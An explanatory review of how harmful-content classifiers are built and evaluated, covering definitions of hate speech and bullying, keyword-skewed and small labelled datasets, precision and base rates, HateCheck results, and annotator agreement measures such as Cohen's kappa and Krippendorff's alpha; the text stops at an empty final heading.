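# Small labelled datasets for harmful-content classification: annotation noise, sample size and generalisation

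## Harmful-content classifiers and how they are trained

A harmful-content classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text, usually a social media post, to a class such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Harmful content covers hate speech, abusive or toxic language, and bullying. Platforms use these classifiers to remove posts or flag them for human moderators, and social scientists use them to measure how much abuse circulates and where. Classifiers are attractive because they can process far more posts than people can. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, put the number of posts on each major platform at hundreds of millions a day, and cite a 2020 report that Facebook had some 15,000 moderators.

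Most classifiers learn from examples. Annotators (crowdworkers, experts or the researchers themselves) read posts and label them, and training then adjusts a statistical model until its output matches their labels. How the annotators understood "hateful" therefore determines what the classifier detects.

### Hate speech, abuse and bullying

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test posts for hate speech classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for being a member of one. The protected characteristics it lists include race, religion, sex and disability. The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, uses a wider definition that includes any pejorative or discriminatory language about people based on their identity. It adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

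The labels depend heavily on which groups are on the list. HateDay (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tweets from a single day, counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful because politics is one of its target categories, whereas HateCheck includes "Death to all capitalists" as an example of a post that is not hate speech. Political hate makes up 66% of the hate that annotators found in the German part of HateDay, so the decision to include politics could determine most of the hateful labels there.

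Language can be abusive without targeting a protected group. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, define abusive language as hurtful language that harms, insults, demeans or intimidates individuals or groups. Offensive language is broader still. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, note that both terms cover rudeness and profanity, but that "abusive" more strongly suggests intent.

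Bullying differs in kind because it is a pattern of behaviour over time. Yi and Zubiaga's (2022) survey of cyberbullying detection defines it as repeated and deliberate aggression towards someone less able to defend themselves. The revised definition in the UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024) softens "repeated" to "often repeated", and the accompanying text allows a single online post to count if others are very likely to share it.

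The invented comment "Nobody wants you on this team, just quit already", posted under a photo of a school football team, is abusive because it demeans the person it addresses. It is not hate speech, because it mentions no protected group, but it probably would be if "you" were changed to "girls like you". Nobody can tell from the post whether it is bullying, because it might be one sour remark between equals or the ninth such message this week from the captain to the newest player.

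Annotators rarely get enough information to judge whether a post is bullying, so many "cyberbullying detectors" detect insulting posts instead. Of the 63 training datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 62 label individual posts, and only three seem to have shown annotators the whole conversation. Of the ten cyberbullying datasets that Yi and Zubiaga examined, three both label whole sessions and follow a rigorous definition.

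The boundary between the other two categories varies between datasets. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, noted that some messages labelled hate speech in one dataset would be only derogatory or offensive under another's guidelines. They proposed classifying abuse instead by whether it targets an individual or a group, and whether it is explicit or implicit (sarcasm, code words). Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues described the same inconsistency in 2025. One dataset in their review reserves "hate speech" for threats and incitement and labels humiliation and insults "offensive", while three others label all of these hate speech. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, analysed 20 definitions and found 14 distinct components. Every definition included a target and some kind of objectionable content, but only some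 mentioned implicit hate.

### From collected posts to a tested model

HateDay is a good illustration of the first steps because it carried them out with unusual care. It started with all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four countries. Most dataset builders search for likely abuse instead, because random samples contain so little of it. HateDay then set guidelines with three classes, hateful, offensive and neutral, and instructed annotators to apply them strictly and leave out their own opinions. Before labelling the dataset, the three annotators for each language or country practised on batches of 100 posts until their chance-corrected agreement passed a set threshold.

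Three annotators then labelled each tweet, and the majority vote determined its class. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, and two of the three agreed on another 6.4%. A majority vote produces a hard label, which assigns one class to each post and discards any disagreement. A soft label preserves disagreement by recording the share of annotators who chose each class.

The researcher then divides the labelled posts into a training set, from which the model learns, a development set for choosing settings such as how long to train, and a test set that stays unused until the end. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, worked with datasets of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 tweets. For four of their five target languages, they set aside 500 posts for development and 2,000 for testing, then trained on samples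 of between 10 and 2,000 of the remaining posts. Setting posts aside from a small dataset leaves fewer for training, and the test set can easily be larger than the training set.

### Three kinds of classifier

A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and whose basic version has about 110 million adjustable numbers, called weights. The researcher adds a small output layer that produces a probability for each class, then feeds in labelled posts. After each batch, the training procedure compares the probabilities with the labels and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. HateCheck fine-tuned BERT this way on 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% were hateful. It counted errors on the hateful class more heavily, because otherwise a model can do well in training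 by mostly ignoring that class.

An embedding-based classifier leaves the pretrained model unchanged. The model converts each post into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A much simpler classifier then learns from the vectors. With logistic regression, the probability that a post with vector *x* is harmful is 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and training only has to find the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For a vector of 768 numbers, that is 769 values, compared with BERT's 110 million, and training takes seconds on an ordinary computer. However, the classifier can only use distinctions that the vectors already contain. If a post that uses a slur and a post that quotes it get nearly the same vector, logistic regression will separate them poorly.

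A prompted classifier needs no training set. The user gives a large language model an instruction, typically with a definition of hate speech, then adds the post and asks for a label. This is called zero-shot prompting. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt makes it few-shot prompting. Neither method changes the model's weights. The definition partly replaces the training labels. Melis and colleagues tested systematic variations of the definition on three small open models and found that the wording changed the results, though not in the same direction for every model. HateDay found that classifiers trained for the task outperformed two prompted models in nearly every comparison, but that was in 2024, and both prompted models had only 8 billion parameters. Prompted models have since improved a great deal.

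### Why accuracy misleads

The base rate is the share of posts that are harmful in the data at hand. In HateDay the average was 0.7% for hate speech. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 posts with that base rate, and the results come out like this (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,832 | 9,930 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

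Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is (49 + 9,832) / 10,000, or 98.8%. A classifier that flags nothing would score higher, at 99.3%, because it would classify all 9,930 harmless posts correctly.

Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 49 of 147, or 33%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here 49 of 70, or 70%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. It is 0.45 for the harmful class and 0.99 for the harmless class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.72, so the 70 harmful posts count for as much as the 9,930 harmless ones. The classifier that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 for the harmful class and a macro F1 of about 0.50.

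Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If half the posts in a dataset are harmful, and the same classifier again flags 70% of the harmful posts and about 1% of the harmless ones, its precision rises from 33% to nearly 99%. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that if 70% of a dataset is hate speech, a system that labels everything as hate gets 70% precision and perfect recall. Scores from datasets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare, and any score needs a trivial baseline for comparison.

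### Testing on posts from elsewhere

Generalisation is a model's ability to handle posts it has not seen. Researchers usually check it with an in-domain test, which uses the held-out part of the same dataset. As Yin and Zubiaga explain, this assumes that training posts, test posts and future posts all come from the same distribution. That is a strong assumption for a collection of abusive posts. If the researchers found their posts by searching for twenty particular slurs, the test posts contain those slurs too, and a model that has memorised the list will score very well.

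In a cross-dataset test, a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another that different people collected and labelled. Scores usually fall, sometimes by 30 points of macro F1. Part of any fall can come from the labels, because the two teams may have defined harmful content differently. For example, a model that learned to treat political insults as hate will lose points on a dataset that doesn't label them as hate.

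A third approach is to write posts specifically to test classifiers. HateCheck, a functional test suite, has 3,728 short cases in 29 categories, each of which tests one ability. Röttger and colleagues chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen categories contain hate in various forms, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless posts that resemble hate. For example, a statement that some group is disgusting is hateful, whereas "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting" is an objection to hate. Templates with a slot for the group's name produce the same sentence about seven different groups. Five annotators checked every case, and HateCheck includes only those for which at least four confirmed the intended label.

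The suite revealed errors that held-out tests had missed. Two BERT classifiers had macro F1 scores of about 0.70 on their own test sets, but they correctly classified only 27% and 33% of posts that quote hate in order to denounce it, and about 12% of posts with negated hate ("No [IDENTITY] deserves to die"). Guessing would have given 50%. The classifiers had apparently learned to associate certain words and phrases with hate and to give little weight to the rest of the sentence.

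Current prompted models do far better on HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four of them in September 2026 and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of non-hateful cases that a model gets right. All four scored between 95% and 97%, compared with 56% and 57% for the two BERT classifiers. The prompted models' scores may be inflated, because HateCheck has been public for years and its cases may be in their training data.

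Many of the remaining errors involve the definition of hate speech. All four models got the same 26 cases wrong, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, which the models label as hate speech but HateCheck's definition excludes. One model mislabelled 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate to denounce it. Another missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, with sex listed as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate this difference.

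*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases covering 34 abilities. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and added tests that make sense only in one language, such as Mandarin abuse written in Latin letters. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) does the same for Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian and Tamil.

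A good HateCheck result has limited value for predicting how a classifier will perform on real posts. The HateCheck paper warns that passing a test only shows the absence of one particular weakness. The test cases are also short, clear and mostly hateful (69%), unlike real posts. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds for flagging a post. The classifiers they tested averaged 87% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on HateDay, a random sample of tweets. Part of that drop reflects the smaller share of hateful posts in HateDay, since a classifier that ranked posts at random would score about 69% on HateCheck and under 1% on HateDay. But the rest reflects a real weakness, and even the best classifier did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time for any language or country.

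## Why labelled collections of abusive text are small and skewed

Abusive posts are numerous but hard to find, because they make up a small share of all posts and somebody has to read a post before labelling it. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages in September 2022, but on average these made up only 0.29% of all tweets. Well-known training datasets contain a few thousand harmful posts each, and sometimes only a few dozen of a particular kind.

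### The arithmetic of rarity

To collect a given number of harmful posts by random sampling, annotators have to label roughly that number divided by the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, 1,000 harmful posts require about 100,000 random posts, or 300,000 judgements if three people vote on each. The other 99,000 posts are harmless. At HateDay's average of 0.7%, the same 1,000 posts require about 429,000 judgements, and at 0.29% they require more than a million. (HateDay and the 2026 audit used tweets from the same day. One likely reason for their different rates is that HateDay counts political hate, whereas the audit applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct.)

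The audit is the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research, with 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets. At a base rate of 0.29%, the sample would contain about 1,600 hateful tweets, though the real number may differ because part of the sample favoured tweets with high engagement. Smaller random samples contain very few hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues found between 31 (Kenya) and 430 (India) in HateDay's samples of 20,000 tweets.

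The cost is considerable but not prohibitive. If each judgement takes ten seconds, 300,000 of them take 833 hours, which would cost about $16,700 at the $20 an hour that the audit assumes for moderators. Crowdworkers can be much cheaper. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, started their trials at five cents for ten tweets, and at that rate 300,000 judgements cost $1,500. But either sum buys only 1,000 examples of one broad class in one language, and a team with a different definition may have to start again.

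### Costs that money does not remove

Labelling abusive text can distress annotators. If three annotators each label the same 1,000 hateful posts, that makes 3,000 readings in total, however the posts were sampled. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in *Web(er) of Hate* and found only nine papers that discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. The protections in those papers include the right to stop at any time, mental health support and regular check-ins.

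Privacy is a particular obstacle for research on bullying, because much of it takes place between children in chats that outsiders cannot read. Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text*, collected posts from ASKfm profiles, where users ask each other questions, often anonymously. They note that real examples of bullying are hard to find on public platforms. Removing names from a conversation may not protect the children's privacy, because classmates could still recognise it.

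Researchers also depend on the platforms for access. *Cyberbullying Detection* (Philipo, Sarwatt and colleagues, 2024) describes Twitter as the only platform that let academics collect posts without tight restrictions. This helps explain why 70 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed come from Twitter, compared with 15 from Facebook. But even for Twitter, the 2026 audit had to rely on data from when researchers still had broad public access, before the company changed hands in late 2022.

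Published datasets also shrink over time. To protect the people who wrote the posts, researchers often release only the posts' ID numbers. Anyone who wants the text has to download it again, without any posts that have since been deleted. When the audit team checked their tweets after five months, 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. Other datasets are unavailable altogether. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets introduced up to March 2022. Only 251 were available in principle, and 21 of those had wrong or expired links.

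### Searching where abuse is likely

Random sampling is costly, so most dataset builders collect text where they expect to find abuse. In Wang and colleagues' review, 73 datasets used keywords or hashtags, 26 used comments sent to particular pages or accounts, and 25 used posts written by particular users. Many combined several methods. Yu and colleagues found random sampling in a third of the datasets whose papers described a procedure, but this count includes datasets that were only partly sampled at random.

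The saving is large. Suppose that one in five posts containing a chosen set of slurs is harmful. Annotators then need to read only 5,000 posts to find 1,000 harmful ones, instead of 100,000. But suppose also that these slurs appear in 0.5% of all posts, and that the overall base rate is 1%. Harmful posts with a slur then make up 0.2 × 0.5%, or 0.1%, of all posts, which is a tenth of the harmful ones. The other nine-tenths had no chance of entering the dataset. (These figures are invented, but any keyword list has the same problem to some degree.)

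A keyword search can also collect text about abuse instead of abusive text. Van Hee and colleagues discuss an earlier collection of tweets containing "bully", "bullied" or "bullying". Many of these tweets are reports of bullying, such as a witness's account of a fight on a train, because people who bully others rarely use the word. Searching by user or topic also skews a collection, because it ties the abusive examples to a few people's writing habits or to one event. Active learning, in which a partly trained model helps choose the next posts to label, is more flexible, but it doesn't produce a random sample either.

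### How three Twitter datasets were built

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) first searched manually for slurs and other terms about minorities. They noted which terms came up often in hateful tweets, then collected tweets for two months using 17 search terms. Some were slurs and others were topics, such as "immigrant" and "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. The search returned 136,052 tweets, of which they labelled 16,914.

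Nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets in the dataset, an average of 219 each. The sexist tweets came from 613 users, but "#mkr", a cooking show's hashtag, was the third most frequent term in them. For racism, the features that most influenced Waseem and Hovy's classifier included fragments of "islam" and "muslim". A model could therefore score well by recognising references to the show, mentions of Islam or the writing style of nine people. As Waseem and Hovy point out, the search also usefully returned harmless tweets with the same words, such as an objection to banning Muslims from entering a country. Training on these near misses helps a classifier learn that the keyword alone does not determine the label.

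Waseem and Hovy released their dataset as tweet IDs, so later downloads lack any tweets that have since been deleted. Hateful tweets made up 31.7% of the original but 26.5% of the copy that Yu and colleagues analysed. Deletions may explain part of the difference, since suspending one of the nine accounts that posted the racist tweets could remove a couple of hundred of them.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, used a much longer list of terms from Hatebase, a website where people report words and phrases as hate speech. They searched for tweets containing these terms and collected 85.4 million tweets from the timelines of the 33,458 users who had written them. They then took a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term, and at least three crowdworkers labelled each one.

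The Hatebase list was poor at finding hate speech. A majority of annotators chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets, and the vote was unanimous for 1.3%. Most of the rest were offensive but not hateful, and some were in the sample only because Hatebase lists words like "bird" and "charlie". Davidson and colleagues recommend a shorter, more precise list, but also call for hateful training data that doesn't contain particular keywords. A shorter list alone would save labelling time but miss even more of the hate speech that uses other words.

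Founta and colleagues tried to keep a random sample and still collect enough abusive tweets. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream in spring 2017 and filtered out spam, retweets and tweets that weren't in English. They then drew 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 from a "boosted" sample, in which every tweet had a strongly negative sentiment score and at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet.

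In a comparison of 10,000 random tweets with the 10,000 boosted ones, abusive and hateful labels made up almost half of all the annotations, with only about 4% coming from the random tweets. If both figures are shares of the combined 20,000, about 8% of the random tweets and more than 80% of the boosted ones were abusive or hateful. This reading fits the overall class shares. The random tweets can include abuse without any listed word, but on this reading more than half of the dataset's harmful posts came from the boosted tweets, an eighth of the dataset that was collected by keyword search.

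| Dataset | Labelled tweets | Harmful or offensive | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 | 20.0% sexist, 11.7% racist | 68.3% neither |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive | 16.6% neither |
| Founta and colleagues (shares of votes) | 80,000 | 7.5% hateful, 11% abusive | 59% normal, 22.5% spam |

Newer datasets are no closer to real base rates. STATE ToxiCN, a 2025 Chinese dataset that *AEGIS* (2026) uses, has 8,029 posts, and 61.55% of them contain hate. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) uses a merged set of 360,493 comments from many public English datasets, and 27% of them are harmful. That share is about 90 times the rate of hate in the 2026 audit. Merging datasets adds examples but does not correct for how each dataset's examples were selected.

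### Bullying and the need for whole conversations

Founta and colleagues offered annotators a separate label for cyberbullying but dropped it after two trial rounds. Annotators seldom chose it, and it never won a majority. This is unsurprising, because a single tweet can't show repetition or an imbalance of power. Power online may depend on popularity, anonymity or technical skill.

Annotators can instead label a session, such as an image with all its comments. Six of the ten datasets in Yi and Zubiaga's survey use sessions, and four of the ten follow a rigorous definition. The three that do both, from Myspace, Instagram and Vine, are among the smallest. The table compares them with two other datasets from the survey and with Van Hee and colleagues' English and Dutch collections.

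| Dataset | What annotators labelled | Size | Bullying share | Bullying examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myspace | Ten-post windows of a thread | 4,813 | 21% | about 1,010 |
| Instagram | Image with its comments | 2,218 | 29% | about 640 |
| Vine | Video with its comments | 970 | 31% | about 300 |
| Formspring | Questions and answers | 12,773 | 8% | about 1,020 |
| YouTube | Isolated posts | 3,468 | 14% | about 490 |
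| ASKfm, English | Posts, in context where possible | 113,698 | 4.7% | 5,375 |
| ASKfm, Dutch | Posts, in context where possible | 78,387 | 6–7% | 5,106 |

Sessions are expensive to label because annotators have to read so much. The Instagram team collected more than three million sessions, excluded those with fewer than 15 comments, and had five crowdworkers label each of the 2,218 in the final dataset. The crowdworkers had to read at least 166,000 comments, counting repeat readings, to produce about 640 examples of bullying. Excluding short sessions gave annotators enough context, but it also removed any bullying in those sessions.

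Even a full session may not reveal a power imbalance, because the comments under a photo do not show who is isolated at school. The definitions are also unclear. The Myspace guidelines count "flaming", a short, heated argument between sides of roughly equal power, as cyberbullying.

Van Hee and colleagues obtained far more examples with a looser definition, which covered any content that is aggressive or hurtful towards a victim, even if it isn't repeated. They also included replies from victims and bystanders, because these can alert a moderator to bullying. The 5,375 English examples are therefore signs of possible bullying, and some are attempts to stop it. The yield can be much lower on Twitter. In *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020), a majority of crowdworkers saw cyberbullying in only 0.7% of tweets, even though the researchers had already filtered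 the sample.

### Which languages and groups the datasets cover

English accounts for 298 of the 492 datasets (61%) in Yu and colleagues' review, followed by Arabic with 8% and Spanish with 6%, although the review found 49 languages in all. Yu and colleagues found that almost every dataset was in English before 2017 and that the range of languages broadened afterwards. Wang and colleagues, whose search ran to early 2025 and covered 36 languages, found no decline in the English share. They suggest that differences in search methods could explain why another review had found a decline.

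The datasets also cover target groups unevenly. Yu and colleagues found that 38% of datasets address race, 35% gender, 32% religion, 22% sexuality and 19% political affiliation, while age, disability, class and body image are rare. More than a third specify no target. The most frequent target is race in English and German datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic and Turkish ones, so combining datasets from several languages may mix different kinds of hate.

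The targets of hate in existing datasets do not match the targets in what people post. Tonneau and colleagues compared existing datasets with HateDay and found that political hate was much more common in HateDay's tweets for two-thirds of the languages and countries. Classifiers performed better where the targets matched more closely.

### Counting harmful examples by subtype

A classifier may learn little about a particular kind of abuse even from a large dataset, because few of the examples may contain it. The released version of Davidson and colleagues' dataset has 24,783 tweets, but only about 1,430 are hate speech. Yu and colleagues used a dictionary of identity terms to estimate the targets of those tweets. Their percentages imply that about 470 concern race, 330 gender and 330 sexuality, but only about 40 concern disability and 30 religion. These counts are rough, since the dictionary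 identified the right target in only 21 of the 33 posts that Yu and colleagues checked.

Setting aside a fifth of the 30 tweets about religion for testing leaves 24 for training. One more mistake on the six test tweets would lower measured recall by 17 percentage points. Low counts also affected the training of Davidson and colleagues' classifier, which handled common forms of hate speech such as anti-Black racism fairly well but was less reliable on rare ones. It classified a tweet calling for the deportation of Chinese people as neither hateful nor offensive.

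Large numbers of harmless posts cannot make up for a shortage of abusive ones. Harmless posts help a classifier learn what not to flag, especially if they resemble abuse, but they are also the easiest to collect. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) compares 14 languages using the same amount of data for each. The chosen dataset with the fewest hateful posts had about 4,500, so the paper used that many hateful posts and an equal number of harmless ones for every language, however large the original dataset was.

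Finding examples of a particular subtype of harmful post by random sampling takes even more posts. The number required is the number of examples wanted, divided by both the base rate of harmful posts and the subtype's share of them. If 1% of posts are harmful and 2% of those target a particular group, 100 examples require 100 / (0.01 × 0.02), or 500,000 posts. At three votes per post, labelling them takes 1.5 million judgements, nearly as many as in the whole 2026 audit.

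## Measuring how far annotators agree

To check whether labels depend on the posts or on who read them, researchers have two or more annotators label the same posts independently and measure how far they agree. Low agreement means that some labels are wrong or that the guidelines don't suit the posts. But high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

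### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of posts to which two annotators gave the same label. But annotators who guess also agree some of the time. Two annotators who choose at random will agree on half the posts if there are two classes, and on a third if there are three. They will agree much more often if one class dominates. If each labels a random 95% of posts harmless, they will agree on 90.5% of posts.

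Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the annotators' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible. The table shows this calculation for two invented collections of 100 posts, each with 90% raw agreement.

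| | Balanced collection | Skewed collection |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose "bullying" | 45 | 5 |
| Both chose "not bullying" | 45 | 85 |
| Only annotator A chose "bullying" | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator B chose "bullying" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement (p_o) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (p_e) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the balanced collection, each annotator labelled 50 posts "bullying". If they had labelled at random at that rate, they would have agreed on "bullying" for 0.5 × 0.5 of the posts and on "not bullying" for another 0.5 × 0.5, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. In the skewed collection, each annotator labelled only 10 posts "bullying", so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

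Artstein and Poesio derive an approximation to kappa for rare classes. Here it is the share of one annotator's "bullying" posts that the other annotator also called bullying. In the skewed collection that share is 5 of 10, or 0.5, slightly above the exact kappa of 0.44.

### Many annotators, missing votes and ordered scales

Cohen's formula is for two annotators. Fleiss's 1971 version handles more by counting pairs of votes. With three annotators, all three pairs agree if the vote on a post is unanimous, and one pair agrees if it splits two to one. p_o is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over all posts. For HateDay, with 93.4% of tweets unanimous and 6.4% split two to one, p_o is 0.934 + 0.064 / 3, or about 0.955. For p_e, Fleiss's version pools everybody's votes. If 14% of all votes are "bullying", p_e is 0.14² + 0.86², or 0.76. Cohen's version uses each annotator's own rates, but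 this seldom makes much difference. In Artstein and Poesio's example, where one annotator chose a class 30 times in 100 and the other 40 times, pooling changes the result from 0.348 to 0.341.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the votes were shuffled among the posts. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two classes and differ on four, so D_o is 0.40. Together they cast 14 votes for one class and six for the other. Two votes drawn at random from these 20 differ with a probability of 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 / 0.442, or 0.095, which means the observers did barely better than chance even though they agreed on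 60% of the items.

With two classes and no missing votes, alpha and kappa are nearly the same. For the skewed collection above, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444. Alpha's advantage is that it can handle missing votes, which are common because crowdworkers rarely label every post in a dataset. It uses whatever pairs of votes exist, weighted so that a post with four votes counts for four and a post with two votes counts for two. A post with a single vote is excluded because there is no other vote to compare it with.

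Alpha also allows some disagreements to count more than others. On a six-point scale of offensiveness, if the distance between two votes is their squared difference, a 5 against a 6 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 6 counts as 25. The choice of distance affects the result. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same votes give an alpha of 0.743 when treated as unordered classes, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as points on a numerical scale.

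### The dispute over rare classes

Critics of kappa regard its fall from 0.80 to 0.44 in the worked example as a paradox, since the annotators agreed on 90 posts both times. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare several alternatives that depend less on the base rate. The simplest, prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, is 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.80 for both collections. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for two classes it sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of posts that the annotators called bullying. AC1 is 0.80 for the balanced collection and 0.88 for the skewed one. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a third measure, the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to raw agreement.

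A coefficient that stays close to raw agreement can be misleading when the class of interest is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a batch of 100 posts of which one is hateful. If one annotator marks that post and the other marks nothing, they agree on 99% of posts and kappa is 0. AC1 would be 0.99, although the second annotator could have produced the same labels without reading the posts. Artstein gives a similar example of a text of 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to passages on the renaming of genes. Two annotators who marked entirely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98% of the text. Kappa would be just below 0, which is the right result if the aim is to find those passages.

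The same two annotators can get very different kappas on different collections. Suppose that each of them recognises 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of an annotator's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.78 | 98% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.72 | 83% |
| 1% | 96% | 0.27 | 31% |

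The annotators are equally careful in every row, but their flags lose precision as harmful posts become rarer, just as a classifier's do, and kappa falls with it. This dependence on the base rate is desirable when judging the labels in a particular collection, but it is a drawback when comparing annotators or guidelines across collections. A team that adds posts from a keyword search will usually raise its kappa even if nobody labels any better.

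Shankar and Bangdiwala also mention an older remedy of reporting agreement separately for each class. For "bullying", this is twice the number of posts that both annotators flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both. It comes to 0.90 for the balanced collection and 0.50 for the skewed one, where agreement on "not bullying" is 0.94. Agreement on the harmful class equals the F1 score of one annotator measured against the other, so researchers can compare it directly with a classifier's F1 on the same posts.

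### Does a definition help?

Low agreement also has causes other than rare classes. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, chose posts that were likely to be hateful. They searched for ten German and English hashtags from the European refugee crisis, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome, and collected 13,766 tweets from early 2016. They removed duplicates, replies, tweets with links or pictures, and tweets that were hard to understand, which left 541. Six researchers then labelled these, two per tweet. All six knew the existing definitions of hate speech, but their alpha was only 0.38.

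In the main study, 56 participants answered an online survey about 20 tweets, which produced 1,120 annotations. They decided whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. Of the participants, 25 were randomly assigned to see a definition, Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 relied on their own understanding.

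Agreement was very low, both among participants who were given a definition of hate speech and among those who were not. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three questions, whereas Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or about 0.67 if some uncertainty is acceptable. The definition did not consistently improve agreement. Participants with the definition called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech and those without it 40.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given those rates, an alpha of 0.18 to 0.29 implies that two participants from the same group agreed on whether a tweet was hate speech only about 60% to 69% of the time.

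The definition did affect answers to the question about bans. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. Their answers to the hate speech and ban questions differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. The participants may instead have taken the policy, a list of prohibitions, as an instruction to ban whatever it covered.

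Averages were much more stable than individual votes. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that considered it hate speech, and the two sets of shares correlated at 0.895. This fits the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single vote and gives a correlation of roughly 0.86 to 0.92 for groups of this size. Twenty-five people can therefore rank tweets by hatefulness fairly dependably, even though a single person's label is unreliable. However, the study used only 20 tweets. Its participants also had just a paragraph of policy and no training, so longer guidelines and practice might improve agreement.

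### Agreement in other datasets

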